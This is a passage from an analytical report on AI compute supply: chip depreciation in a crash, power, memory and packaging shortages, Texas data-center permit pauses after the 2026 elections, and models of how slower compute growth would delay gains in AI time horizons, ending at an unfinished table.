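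Whether chip rents fall depends on the cause of the crash. If customers stop wanting AI services, owners will compete to rent out idle chips and rents will drop. If lenders panic while customers still want more compute, fewer new chips will arrive and rents may rise. An AI company with plenty of cash could do well in the first case by renting compute cheaply for its experiments, but would have to pay more in the second.

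New purchases would fall in either case. In one IMF scenario, also reported by Financial Express, a reversal of AI investment lowers total world investment by up to 1.3% by 2028. World investment is very roughly $30 trillion a year, so the drop would be up to about $400 billion, or around a quarter of what TrendForce expects nine large companies to spend in 2027. AI spending might fall by more than that, because other investment could replace part of it. If chip production halved, the world's stock of chips would still grow by about 30% in 2028, so purchases would have to fall a long way before the stock shrank.

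An extreme case shows how quickly the stock would age. Suppose the world ends 2027 with the 100 million H100-equivalents in Dean's forecast and nobody buys another chip. More than half would be less than a year old, so little would change at first:

| End of year | Stock if chips last four years | Stock if chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100M | 100M |
| 2028 | 96M | 100M |
| 2029 | 85M | 100M |
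| 2030 | 60M | 96M |
| 2031 | 0 | 85M |
| 2032 | 0 | 60M |
| 2033 | 0 | 0 |

If chips last four years, companies would need to buy an average of 25 million H100-equivalents a year to hold the stock at 100 million, which is less than half of Dean's figure for 2027 production. At the prices implied by the earlier calculation for 2028, that would cost about $300 billion a year. The four largest hyperscalers already generate more than twice that much cash from their operations, so they could maintain the world's stock without borrowing. They would do so only if they expected the chips to earn back their cost.

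Chips might also stay in use longer in a crash than in a boom. Companies usually replace a working chip because a newer one would earn more from the same space and electricity. If they bought fewer new chips, they would have less reason to remove the old ones. Six years could then be a better guess for a chip's useful life than four, although old chips would still use more electricity per calculation and eventually break down.

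Chips left behind by a crash would be useful for a few years at most. This limits the argument, which defenders of the boom sometimes make, that even a crash would leave useful infrastructure, as the railway and telecom crashes did. A crash in 2028 would leave plenty of compute for AI research in 2029 and 2030, but if investment took as long to recover as it did after the telecom crash, almost all of those chips would be gone before the recovery.

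The buildings and power equipment would last much longer, but they make up less than half of the cost. Microsoft spends about three quarters of its capital budget on short-lived equipment. The most valuable thing left behind might be a site's connection to the electricity grid, because the IMF says a new one now takes two to seven years to obtain. A company that bought a bankrupt owner's site could fill it with new chips without waiting for power.

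## Can electricity, construction and chip supply keep up?

A company with enough money for a data center still needs chips, permission to build and a site with power, all of which are hard to get in late 2026. Memory chips will probably be the tightest limit on the world's supply of AI compute in 2027, and electricity in 2028. Compute would keep growing despite these shortages, but growth of 2.25x in 2028 looks unlikely.

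### Electricity

Most data centers take their power from the grid. Before connecting one, the utility has to check that its lines and power plants can handle the extra load, and it often has to build more of them. In Northern Virginia, Frankfurt and London, the wait for a connection is now three to four years, according to Bernstein research described in Asianet Newsable's *Global data centre buildout to slow, cancellations to rise*. High-voltage transformers and switchgear (the equipment that controls and protects circuits) take 80 to 100 weeks to arrive. Bernstein estimates that 35 to 40% of announced capacity worldwide is at risk of delay or cancellation.

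A developer can avoid the grid queue by generating its own electricity, usually from gas. Chevron, for example, has a project in Texas to supply Microsoft without using the grid, according to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (2026). But there is also a queue for turbines. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, expects to have at least 130 GW of gas equipment under contract by the end of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026). By comparison, all the world's AI data centers would need 62 GW at the end of 2027 on Dean's path. Many of the turbines will go to ordinary utilities. Some orders, like SoftBank's, are precautionary, so the queue may shorten as buyers give up their places.

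Morgan Stanley expects American data centers to be 32 GW short of power by 2028, or about 34% of what developers need. The estimate already counts possible supply from gas turbines and fuel cells, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026). But the shortfall is relative to very large plans. The percentage implies a total need of about 94 GW, of which developers would still get around 62 GW.

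Wallstreetcn's *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg column, puts the power shortfall at a third of the power that Morgan Stanley's forecast of chip sales would require. Developers never build many of the sites they announce, but this estimate is based on forecast chip sales, so by this measure the shortage is real even if developers drop their most speculative projects.

Bernstein and Morgan Stanley disagree about how long shortages will last. Bernstein thinks the backlog should clear after 2027, as new power plants open and cooling designs become standard. Morgan Stanley expects the US power shortfall to grow to about 72 GW in 2029. The longer estimate seems more likely for places with long queues, since a developer who joined a three-year queue in late 2026 would not get power until late 2029.

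Building abroad offers limited relief. Morgan Stanley has lowered its estimate of the American share of world computing capacity from 60% to 55%, but it left the 32 GW gap unchanged because newer chip systems need more power, according to ANI's *Morgan Stanley cuts US global computing share forecast to 55 pc*. The bank already assumes that American hyperscalers will move 14 GW of demand to Asia by 2030. It thinks Europe has too little spare power and slow planning approvals, and that conflict makes the Middle East a difficult place to build.

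Companies can also get more compute from the power they already have. BloombergNEF, an energy research group, suggests replacing old chips in existing data centers with Nvidia's newest ones. If energy efficiency improves by 1.26x a year, as Dean assumes, replacing three-year-old chips would double the compute at a site without extra power. The owner would have to buy new chips sooner and find another use for the old ones, but upgrading could be much faster than waiting for a grid connection.

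### The Texas pause

In 2026, Texas became the clearest case of a government adding to these delays. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-center project waiting to connect to the state's main grid and stopped new approvals until the audit was complete. Developers had asked ERCOT, which runs the grid, to connect more than 474 GW of new demand, about 90% of it for data centers (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). The grid's record demand was 91 GW.

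Developers will build only a fraction of the 474 GW. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs Texas's utility regulator, said in June that much of the load would never come, according to Kern. A developer can apply for several connections and use only one. A 2025 state law tries to discourage this by making applicants prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades it needs and disclose duplicate requests in the state.

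The August order also had large exceptions. It did not cover approved sites already under construction, sites that generate their own power, or parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). But on September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data-center projects. This affected sites with their own gas plants, which need air-pollution permits even if they never connect to the grid.

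The freeze on environmental permits for data centers lasted eight weeks. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned for a stricter pause. The agency then resumed normal reviews after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information on the projects' effects on communities, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Kern reports that the first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

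ERCOT plans to finish the audit by December 10 and present it to the regulator on December 17, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Hinojosa takes office about a month later, on January 19, and has promised to stop new data-center approvals until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. The session runs until May 2027, so her pause could last several months. A bill co-authored by a majority of the state senate would take effect on September 1, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. The article also reports that Hinojosa doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval.

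Estimates of the capacity this would protect differ fivefold. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* reports that the research firm Modo Energy counts 25 GW under construction in Texas, another 4.6 GW with permits and 90 GW at an earlier stage. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, from Life:Powered, reports that the property firm Cushman & Wakefield counts 4.7 GW under construction. One possible explanation is that Modo counts a whole campus once work begins, while Cushman & Wakefield counts only the buildings in progress. Texas could keep opening data centers for years under a moratorium if 25 GW is right, but would run out of approved projects much sooner if the lower figure is.

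Either way, a pause in early 2027 would have little effect on compute that year, because a large site that loses six months waiting for approval would normally have opened in 2028 or 2029.

### Local opposition after the November elections

The election results made similar restrictions more likely elsewhere. Democrats won governorships from Republicans in at least five states, including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) reports that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation of data centers, and that 12 supported a ban or moratorium. Voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 local referendums with complete counts.

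About three quarters of voters opposed a new data center in their community, but about a quarter called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, far fewer than said the same about the cost of living or corruption. A governor may therefore be able to accept projects that offer something in return, such as paying for their own grid upgrades. David Crowley, the governor-elect of Wisconsin, was considering rules to protect residents from data centers' energy costs, as well as requirements for local support.

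Georgia, the third-largest American data-center market, may act fastest. Its governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, said she would immediately sign an order pausing new construction, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. Northern Virginia is the largest market, and Loudoun County there voted in September, before the election, to pause new applications, according to a headline carried by DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* (2026).

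Analysts' estimates of the damage vary. Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research told CBS News that Hinojosa's victory could stall 13 GW in Texas alone. Morgan Stanley expects about 5 GW planned nationwide for 2028 to arrive in 2029 instead, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). If the 94 GW that developers need is spread evenly over 2026 to 2028, 5 GW is about a sixth of one year's total. The bank also expects the major cloud companies to keep most of their spending plans.

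Morgan Stanley's estimate seems closer to what the rules would do, because a moratorium on new approvals delays new projects without affecting existing ones. But the estimate assumes that governors will keep their pauses short and that lenders will wait. A company paying 15% interest may not survive a year's delay, though a hyperscaler easily could.

### Late deliveries

Some capacity was already late before the elections. The late deliveries that made Microsoft lower its 2026 forecast also left its July–September spending almost $5 billion below the planned $50 billion. UDN reported that Amy Hood expected part of the missing capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027.

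The reported figures don't show why the suppliers were late. A neocloud can be late because its building has no power, its chips haven't arrived, or a lender has delayed a payment.

About 75% of Microsoft's spending that quarter went to short-lived equipment such as chips, up from about 66% in the previous three quarters and 50% a year earlier. This is probably partly because Microsoft moved money from new buildings into equipping the ones it has. But the share of finance leases, many of which cover buildings, also fell, and Microsoft's new accounting for leases would raise the equipment share even if its plans had not changed.

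Other signs of delay are harder to interpret. Developers had not begun work on half of the large data centers announced in 2026, according to data from the market intelligence firm Currence, cited by Wallstreetcn. This is weak evidence of delay, because a project announced in the summer might not be due to start until the following year. A more worrying sign is that first-time developers lead nearly half of the American capacity in the construction pipeline, according to BloombergNEF. They have less experience of getting permits, equipment and skilled workers in the right order.

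Some delay is normal in a boom. Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (July 2026) reported a warning that as much as half of the year's planned capacity could be late. The buildout still stayed close to Dean's path, because he had not assumed that companies would finish everything they announced.

### Memory

AI processors use stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Each stack consists of several layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers.

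SK Hynix, one of the three main suppliers, says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Long-term contracts cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the company is negotiating with customers over the rest. It expects the shortage to last through 2030, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026).

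SK Hynix benefits when customers and investors believe memory will stay scarce, but its results support the claim. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than four times that of a year earlier, and its operating margin was about 80%. Production could hardly have quadrupled in a year, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices. The contracts also require deposits, which makes it more expensive for customers to order memory they don't need.

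Customers have asked SK Hynix for more than twice what it can supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). Some of those requests probably overlap with orders placed with other suppliers. Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, so customers have at least one other large source.

Building more factories increases supply only slowly. SK Hynix warned that more investment may not bring more supply, because HBM takes more manufacturing steps than ordinary DRAM and each new generation of the process adds less output. Its next large factory, in Yongin, South Korea, begins production in 2027. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report that SK Hynix is putting up the buildings for new factories early but will open their clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. This protects the company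 against a glut, but extra supply will arrive some time after customers have shown they want it.

Chip designers can also use less memory in each processor. Some of SK Hynix's customers are considering stacks with eight layers instead of twelve. The same number of layers could then make 50% more stacks, enough to build more processors. SK Hynix says larger-capacity layers in the next generation will make up for much of the capacity lost per stack.

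This change would make compute statistics overstate what the machines can do, because a count of H100-equivalents ignores memory. A processor with less memory may run large models less efficiently, and the fast scenarios need enough memory to run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers.

### Packaging and wafers

TSMC joins processors and memory stacks using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company was short of capacity for CoWoS and for its most advanced processor wafers in the third quarter of 2026. Wafers have become scarce earlier than Dean expected.

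Reports differ on how much chip-packaging capacity TSMC plans to add. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives industry estimates of just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts the figure at 130,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028.

The research firm DIGITIMES estimates that TSMC's customers will need an average of 180,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If TSMC starts that year at 130,000 and ends it at 227,000, its average will be almost exactly what customers need. If it instead takes until the end of 2028 to reach 260,000, its 2027 average will be around 160,000, about 10% too little.

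Other companies can do some of the packaging. DIGITIMES expects ASE and Amkor, two packaging firms, to handle 466,000 wafers in 2027 using methods similar to TSMC's, or 5.5 times as many as in 2026. Most would be for server CPUs that would otherwise compete with AI chips for TSMC's capacity. Amazon plans to use Intel's rival packaging method for some of its AI chips in 2027, and Google plans to do the same in 2028. According to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, hinted that TSMC would help customers who couldn't get enough from Intel.

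Packaging is therefore unlikely to keep AI compute below Dean's projection for 2027. DIGITIMES expects manufacturers to ship 26 million high-end AI accelerators for cloud use that year. These would match Dean's 60 million H100-equivalents if they averaged 2.3 times the performance of an H100, and Dean expected Nvidia's standard 2027 chip to have about six times the performance.

Wafer supply will also grow. TSMC has nearly 20 factory projects under way, and its capacity for its newest process will more than double in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). A new factory in Tainan should begin mass production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter, and a second in Tainan in the first half of 2028. AI chips will share this capacity with phones and other products. TSMC can give AI a larger share by charging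 more, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company is considering higher prices for wafers and packaging.

### The machines that print the chips

The most advanced chip factories print patterns on wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers wait about 12 to 18 months for new ASML equipment, and that it takes around two years from order to install it and bring an upgraded factory to full output. Machines ordered in December 2026 would therefore add little to the compute available in 2028.

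Lithography is more likely to slow growth around 2030. In their forecast for *Europe 2031*, Juijn and colleagues use an estimate that the world will have about 700 EUV machines by 2031. If those machines made nothing else, they could make chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI data centers from 2026 onwards. Juijn and colleagues expect the world to add about 340 GW, which would take around 40% of that capacity. They still treat lithography as the main cause of slower growth because phones, computers and other products need the same machines, and it is hard to say how much of those products' share AI companies could buy.

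### Which limit comes first?

In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Power was the tightest of the four limits it examined, followed by chips. Epoch expected packaging and memory to restrict chip production more than wafers would. Two years later, memory and packaging are still short, wafers are short too, and local opposition has become a serious constraint.

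Sources disagree about whether chips or places to put them are scarcer. Morgan Stanley's analysts think manufacturers are already making more chips than developers can house, according to Wallstreetcn. Brandt Vermillion of Modo Energy told Zeitlin that if Hinojosa exempts projects that already have permits, chip supply should worry Texas developers more than her moratorium. Both can be right about different companies. SK Hynix reported that the big cloud companies had more than doubled their secured power capacity in a year, so the power shortage may fall mostly on smaller developers.

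The evidence points slightly towards memory, rather than power, as the main constraint in 2027. Buyers are paying SK Hynix enough to give it an 80% operating margin, which they would be unlikely to do if they had nowhere to use the chips. Power equipment maker GE Vernova's comparable margin was about 15%, though much of its revenue comes from older orders at lower prices. Margins can show that memory is scarce, but they can't rule out a power shortage, because a place in a grid queue has no market price.

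Power looks tighter in 2028. Morgan Stanley expects global data center capacity to grow from 136 GW at the end of 2026 to 316 GW in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026). At a constant percentage growth rate, the world would add about 32 GW in 2027 and 39 GW in 2028. These figures cover only computing equipment. If three quarters of the additions go to AI, as the International Energy Agency expects, and cooling and other losses add a fifth, AI would get about 29 GW in 2027 and 35 GW in 2028.

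| | Power available for new AI capacity | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about 29 GW | 33 GW on Dean's path |
| 2028 | about 35 GW | 55 GW to keep growing 2.25x |

The shortfall for 2027 is smaller than the errors in these estimates, but the one for 2028 is not. With 35 GW, companies could run about 80 million new H100-equivalents in 2028. If they already had 100 million, the stock would grow to 1.8 times its size. If each H100-equivalent needs as much power as Epoch's figures imply, companies could run only about 50 million new ones, and the stock would grow to 1.5 times its size.

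Packaging would allow more than that. TSMC's plans imply that it will package about 1.4 times as many wafers in 2028 as in 2027. If chips also became 1.35 times as efficient for their size, production could rise from 60 million H100-equivalents to about 110 million. Memory is harder to judge. SK Hynix expects DRAM supply to grow by only about 25% in 2027, much less than AI companies need, so they would have to take memory from phones and computers or use less of it in each chip.

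### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI argues that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to its lead time, the period between planning a project and using it. A small company can rent chips almost immediately. A larger one has to buy them and build a data center to house them, and the largest must also wait for suppliers to build new factories. The table gives Epoch's estimates of investment and lead time, with the latest date a company could start and still finish by mid-2028.

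| What the company needs | Investment | Lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30M | almost none | mid-2028 |
| Its own chips | $30M–$1B | about half a year | end of 2027 |
| A data center | $3B | 1–2 years | mid-2026 to mid-2027 |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10B–$30B | 2–3 years | mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30B | 2 years | mid-2026 |
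| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300B | 4–5 years | mid-2023 to mid-2024 |

The investment column shows how much a company would be spending on compute when it reached each constraint, so the $300 billion figure is not the cost of a new factory.

These delays add up. When Epoch wrote its analysis, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch estimated that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. The slowdown applies more to a company's total compute than to its training runs. Epoch thought the leading companies could still increase training compute 5x a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training.

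The slowdown has not yet appeared in OpenAI's spending. Its compute budget for 2026 is about three times the previous year's, well above 2.2x. One reason may be that OpenAI rents from several companies, which can build at the same time and take on much of the risk.

Lead times also vary more than the table shows. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site may take four or five years. Epoch accepts that companies could shorten lead times by applying for permits before they have funding, and that each tenfold increase might add as little as four months to them. AI help with designing and building data centers could shorten them further, though Epoch calls this very speculative. Robots might eventually speed up construction, but a superhuman coder could not get electrical transformers delivered sooner.

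### What is already settled for 2028

By December 2026, it is too late to start a new leading-edge chip factory for 2028, and nearly too late to order transformers for a site that has to open by mid-2028. The table's dates are optimistic for chip factories because they leave out the time needed to package the chips and install them in a working data center.

Companies can still change who gets the chips and where they go. They can start smaller data centers, replace old chips, buy packaging from other suppliers or rent capacity that someone else has started building. They can also cancel projects, so supply in 2028 could fall well below what suppliers are planning. It is unlikely to rise far above those plans, however much money investors offer.

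A fall in spending would take time to reduce growth in compute, because companies usually cut new projects before they abandon half-finished ones. Suppose a company opens 1 GW of data centers every year. Each site takes two years to build and costs $40 billion, of which $10 billion is for the building and power equipment and $30 billion is for chips and other hardware that the company buys just before opening. At the start of 2027 it stops beginning new sites but finishes those under way:

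| | New sites started | Spending | Capacity opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 GW | $40B | 1 GW |
| 2027 | none | $37.5B | 1 GW |
| 2028 | none | $32.5B | 1 GW |
| 2029 | none | none | none |

The company keeps opening as much capacity as before for two years after it decides to stop expanding. Its capital spending also hardly falls at first, because most of it buys equipment for sites the company has already begun. Investors watching only that spending might think the company was still expanding.

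A sudden cut in chip orders would have a faster effect. Hyperscalers buy servers only months before they need them, according to Wallstreetcn, so their compute could stop growing within a year of the cut. They would have little reason to cut orders unless demand had collapsed or they had run out of cash, since an empty data center earns nothing. AI companies already hold nearly $350 billion of assets not yet in use, and they will want to finish the most promising ones.

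Chipmakers would respond more slowly. If orders fell in 2027, SK Hynix could postpone installing machines in its new buildings, and TSMC could delay factories planned for 2029 or later. Customers who wanted more chips again in 2028 would have to wait for equipment and construction. Even a one-year slump in spending in 2027 would therefore reduce compute mostly between 2028 and 2030.

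## If compute grows more slowly, how much does AI progress slow?

Slower growth in compute would slow AI progress too, but probably by less. If growth in compute halved, growth in time horizons would probably fall by between a quarter and a half. The figure depends on how much companies need extra chips to discover better algorithms, which nobody has measured well.

Growth here is measured in logarithms, so halving the growth of compute that rises 4x a year (two doublings) leaves 2x a year (one doubling). Halving the 2.25x growth that Dean assumed for the world's chips likewise gives 1.5x, about what the more pessimistic estimate of power supply would allow in 2028.

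### A model in which algorithms depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that progress would slow in proportion to compute. In their theory, an AI system's time horizon, *Y*, depends on its training compute, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

If *A* doubles, a company gets the same horizon from half the compute. To explain how *A* rises, they borrow a standard economic model of research:

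rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*E* is experiment compute. A higher λ means extra experiments speed up research more, and a higher β means each further improvement is harder to find than the last.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth of algorithms, which is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. That ratio is steady only when *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast, so *A* must grow λ/β times as fast as *E*. If experiment compute starts to grow more slowly, the extra experiments no longer fully make up for ideas getting harder to find, and algorithmic progress slows until *A* is again growing λ/β times as fast as *E*.

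Whitfill and colleagues also assume that a company divides its research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Then *C* and *E* grow at the same rate as the total, and:

growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1% rise in training compute, with algorithms unchanged. METR's time horizons and OpenAI's estimated research compute both grew at fairly constant rates up to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, horizon growth will remain the same multiple of compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

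To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. The researchers estimated the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama models' horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

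Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, over a roughly 10,000-fold range. After a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute, a single slope explained about 95% of the variation within the groups. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. The gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

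The model's structure rules out a software-only takeoff. Its equation for algorithmic progress doesn't include researchers, human or AI, so in the model a company that ran a million more AI researchers would make no extra progress without more compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and claim the model is accurate only until such a takeoff begins.

Hiring more human researchers changes the result only slightly. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6x a year, and if hiring continued at that pace, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could make a larger difference, because a company can increase their number much faster than it can hire people.

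### Where the seven-year delay comes from

For their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They converted dollars to FLOP by assuming that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In this forecast, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028, then more slowly. After 2030 it keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate.

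If compute grows more slowly, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would reach that horizon about seven years later than under simple extrapolation.

The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that standard later, so more of the progress toward it happens after the slowdown begins. If growth fell to a third of its old rate, a milestone that was two years away when the slowdown began would take six years, a delay of four. One that was three and a half years away would take ten and a half, a delay of seven.

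Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute rose, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. The largest Llama and Qwen models showed possible signs of such a fall.

But the seven-year figure depends heavily on the trend they start from, in which horizons double about every seven months. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends both that trend and the faster one since 2024, in which horizons double every four months. AI would be able to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability at the end of 2029 on the slower trend and at the end of 2027 on the faster one. Requiring 80% reliability adds around a year to the slower forecast but only a few months to the faster one.

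If the faster trend continued until 2028, models would reach both milestones before the slowdown in compute had much effect, and most of the seven-year delay would disappear. Later milestones would still be delayed. The length of the delay therefore depends on how far AI has advanced when compute growth slows.

OpenAI also raised its spending plans in 2026. If it can pay for the extra compute, the slowdown may be milder or start later than in the forecast.

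### What METR has found since

Compute kept growing fast through 2026, so nobody has yet seen what happens to time horizons when that growth slows. But in Whitfill and colleagues' OpenAI data, horizons and compute grew at nearly the same rate, so if compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon should double about every six months.

Horizons have grown faster than that. METR (2026) re-measured them in January with a larger set of tasks and found that they had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. At 131 days, the horizon rises almost sevenfold in a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew only fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough, because Epoch's figure covers all of OpenAI's compute while the theory concerns only the part used for research.

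The speedup may be temporary. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggested that progress had been faster since 2024 because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Under this explanation, which he leaned towards, companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at that pace once it took up most of their training compute. He thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not.

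There was little sign of that slowdown by November 2026. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

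METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, challenges the proportional rule more directly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to internal data and found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

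If progress followed compute alone, Anthropic's compute growth would have had to double to explain the doubling in its pace of progress. On METR's central figures, AI assistance accounts for 80% of that increase, or about 40% of the current pace. A compute slump would reduce this assistance too, because the AI assistants also run on chips. But the 40% share suggests that research labor, which Whitfill and colleagues left out of their main model, now matters a good deal.

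The evidence has large gaps. METR says that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi finds the acceleration convincing but notes that it is clear only when unreleased models are included. Results from the public models alone would also fit an unchanged pace with one sudden jump.

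Time horizons may also be a poor guide to how much useful work AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the time horizon at 80% success on real research tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. If so, benchmark results overstate how quickly AI is becoming useful to researchers, whether or not compute growth slows.

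Time horizons are also an uneven measure of AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

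This weakens the assumption that γ is constant. The Llama and Qwen models were well behind the best models and probably had horizons in or near the easy range, where a small improvement makes the horizon much longer. At longer horizons, the same increase in compute might lengthen the horizon less.

### Why past data cannot separate compute from algorithms

Suppose horizons doubled three times a year while compute and algorithms both improved steadily. One researcher could attribute two thirds of the growth to compute and another only one third, with algorithms explaining the rest. Both would fit every past measurement, because each input makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and adding straight lines in any proportion gives another straight line. Their predictions would not differ until one of the inputs sped up or slowed down.

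The data hardly show a clear case of compute growth slowing. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds steady recent growth when it excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their training compute to simulate games. When they are included, the best fit shows growth slowing in 2018 to 3.3x a year. This possible slowdown depends on two unusual systems and predates METR's time-horizon series.

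Comparing models within a family avoids part of the problem, because it varies compute while holding algorithms nearly fixed. Whitfill and colleagues used their Llama and Qwen results to estimate how much of the growth in horizons came from training compute, and attributed the rest to algorithms. They found that algorithms had improved about 3.5x a year, but the 95% confidence interval was 1.9x to 37x, so the contribution of algorithms is very uncertain even when compute's effect is measured directly.

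This method also can't show what produced the better algorithms. While companies were adding chips for experiments, they were also hiring researchers and giving them better AI tools. New ideas might keep coming at nearly the same rate after compute growth slowed if most of them came from the extra researchers, but would come more slowly if they depended on running more and larger experiments.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* examines whether the most important algorithmic improvements also work in small models. If their benefits appear only at large scale, researchers without much compute may never discover that these improvements work.

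History is even less useful for judging the effect of AI assistance, because there was little of it until recently. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a forecasting model that depends mainly on AI automating AI research. Its author wanted to test the model on earlier years, but thought this was probably impossible because there was minimal automation before 2025.

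### How much the uncertainty matters

Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, with half of the growth coming directly from compute and half from better algorithms. *AI 2027* assumes this split, and Whitfill and colleagues' figures imply almost the same one. An eightfold increase, such as from 21 hours to about one month (167 working hours), would then take three doublings, or 12 months.

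Now compute growth halves, for example from 4x a year to 2x. The direct contribution of compute falls from 50% of the original pace to 25%. The contribution of algorithms depends on how closely their progress follows compute:

| How much algorithmic progress depends on compute | Contribution of algorithms | New pace, compared with the old | Time to an eightfold longer horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
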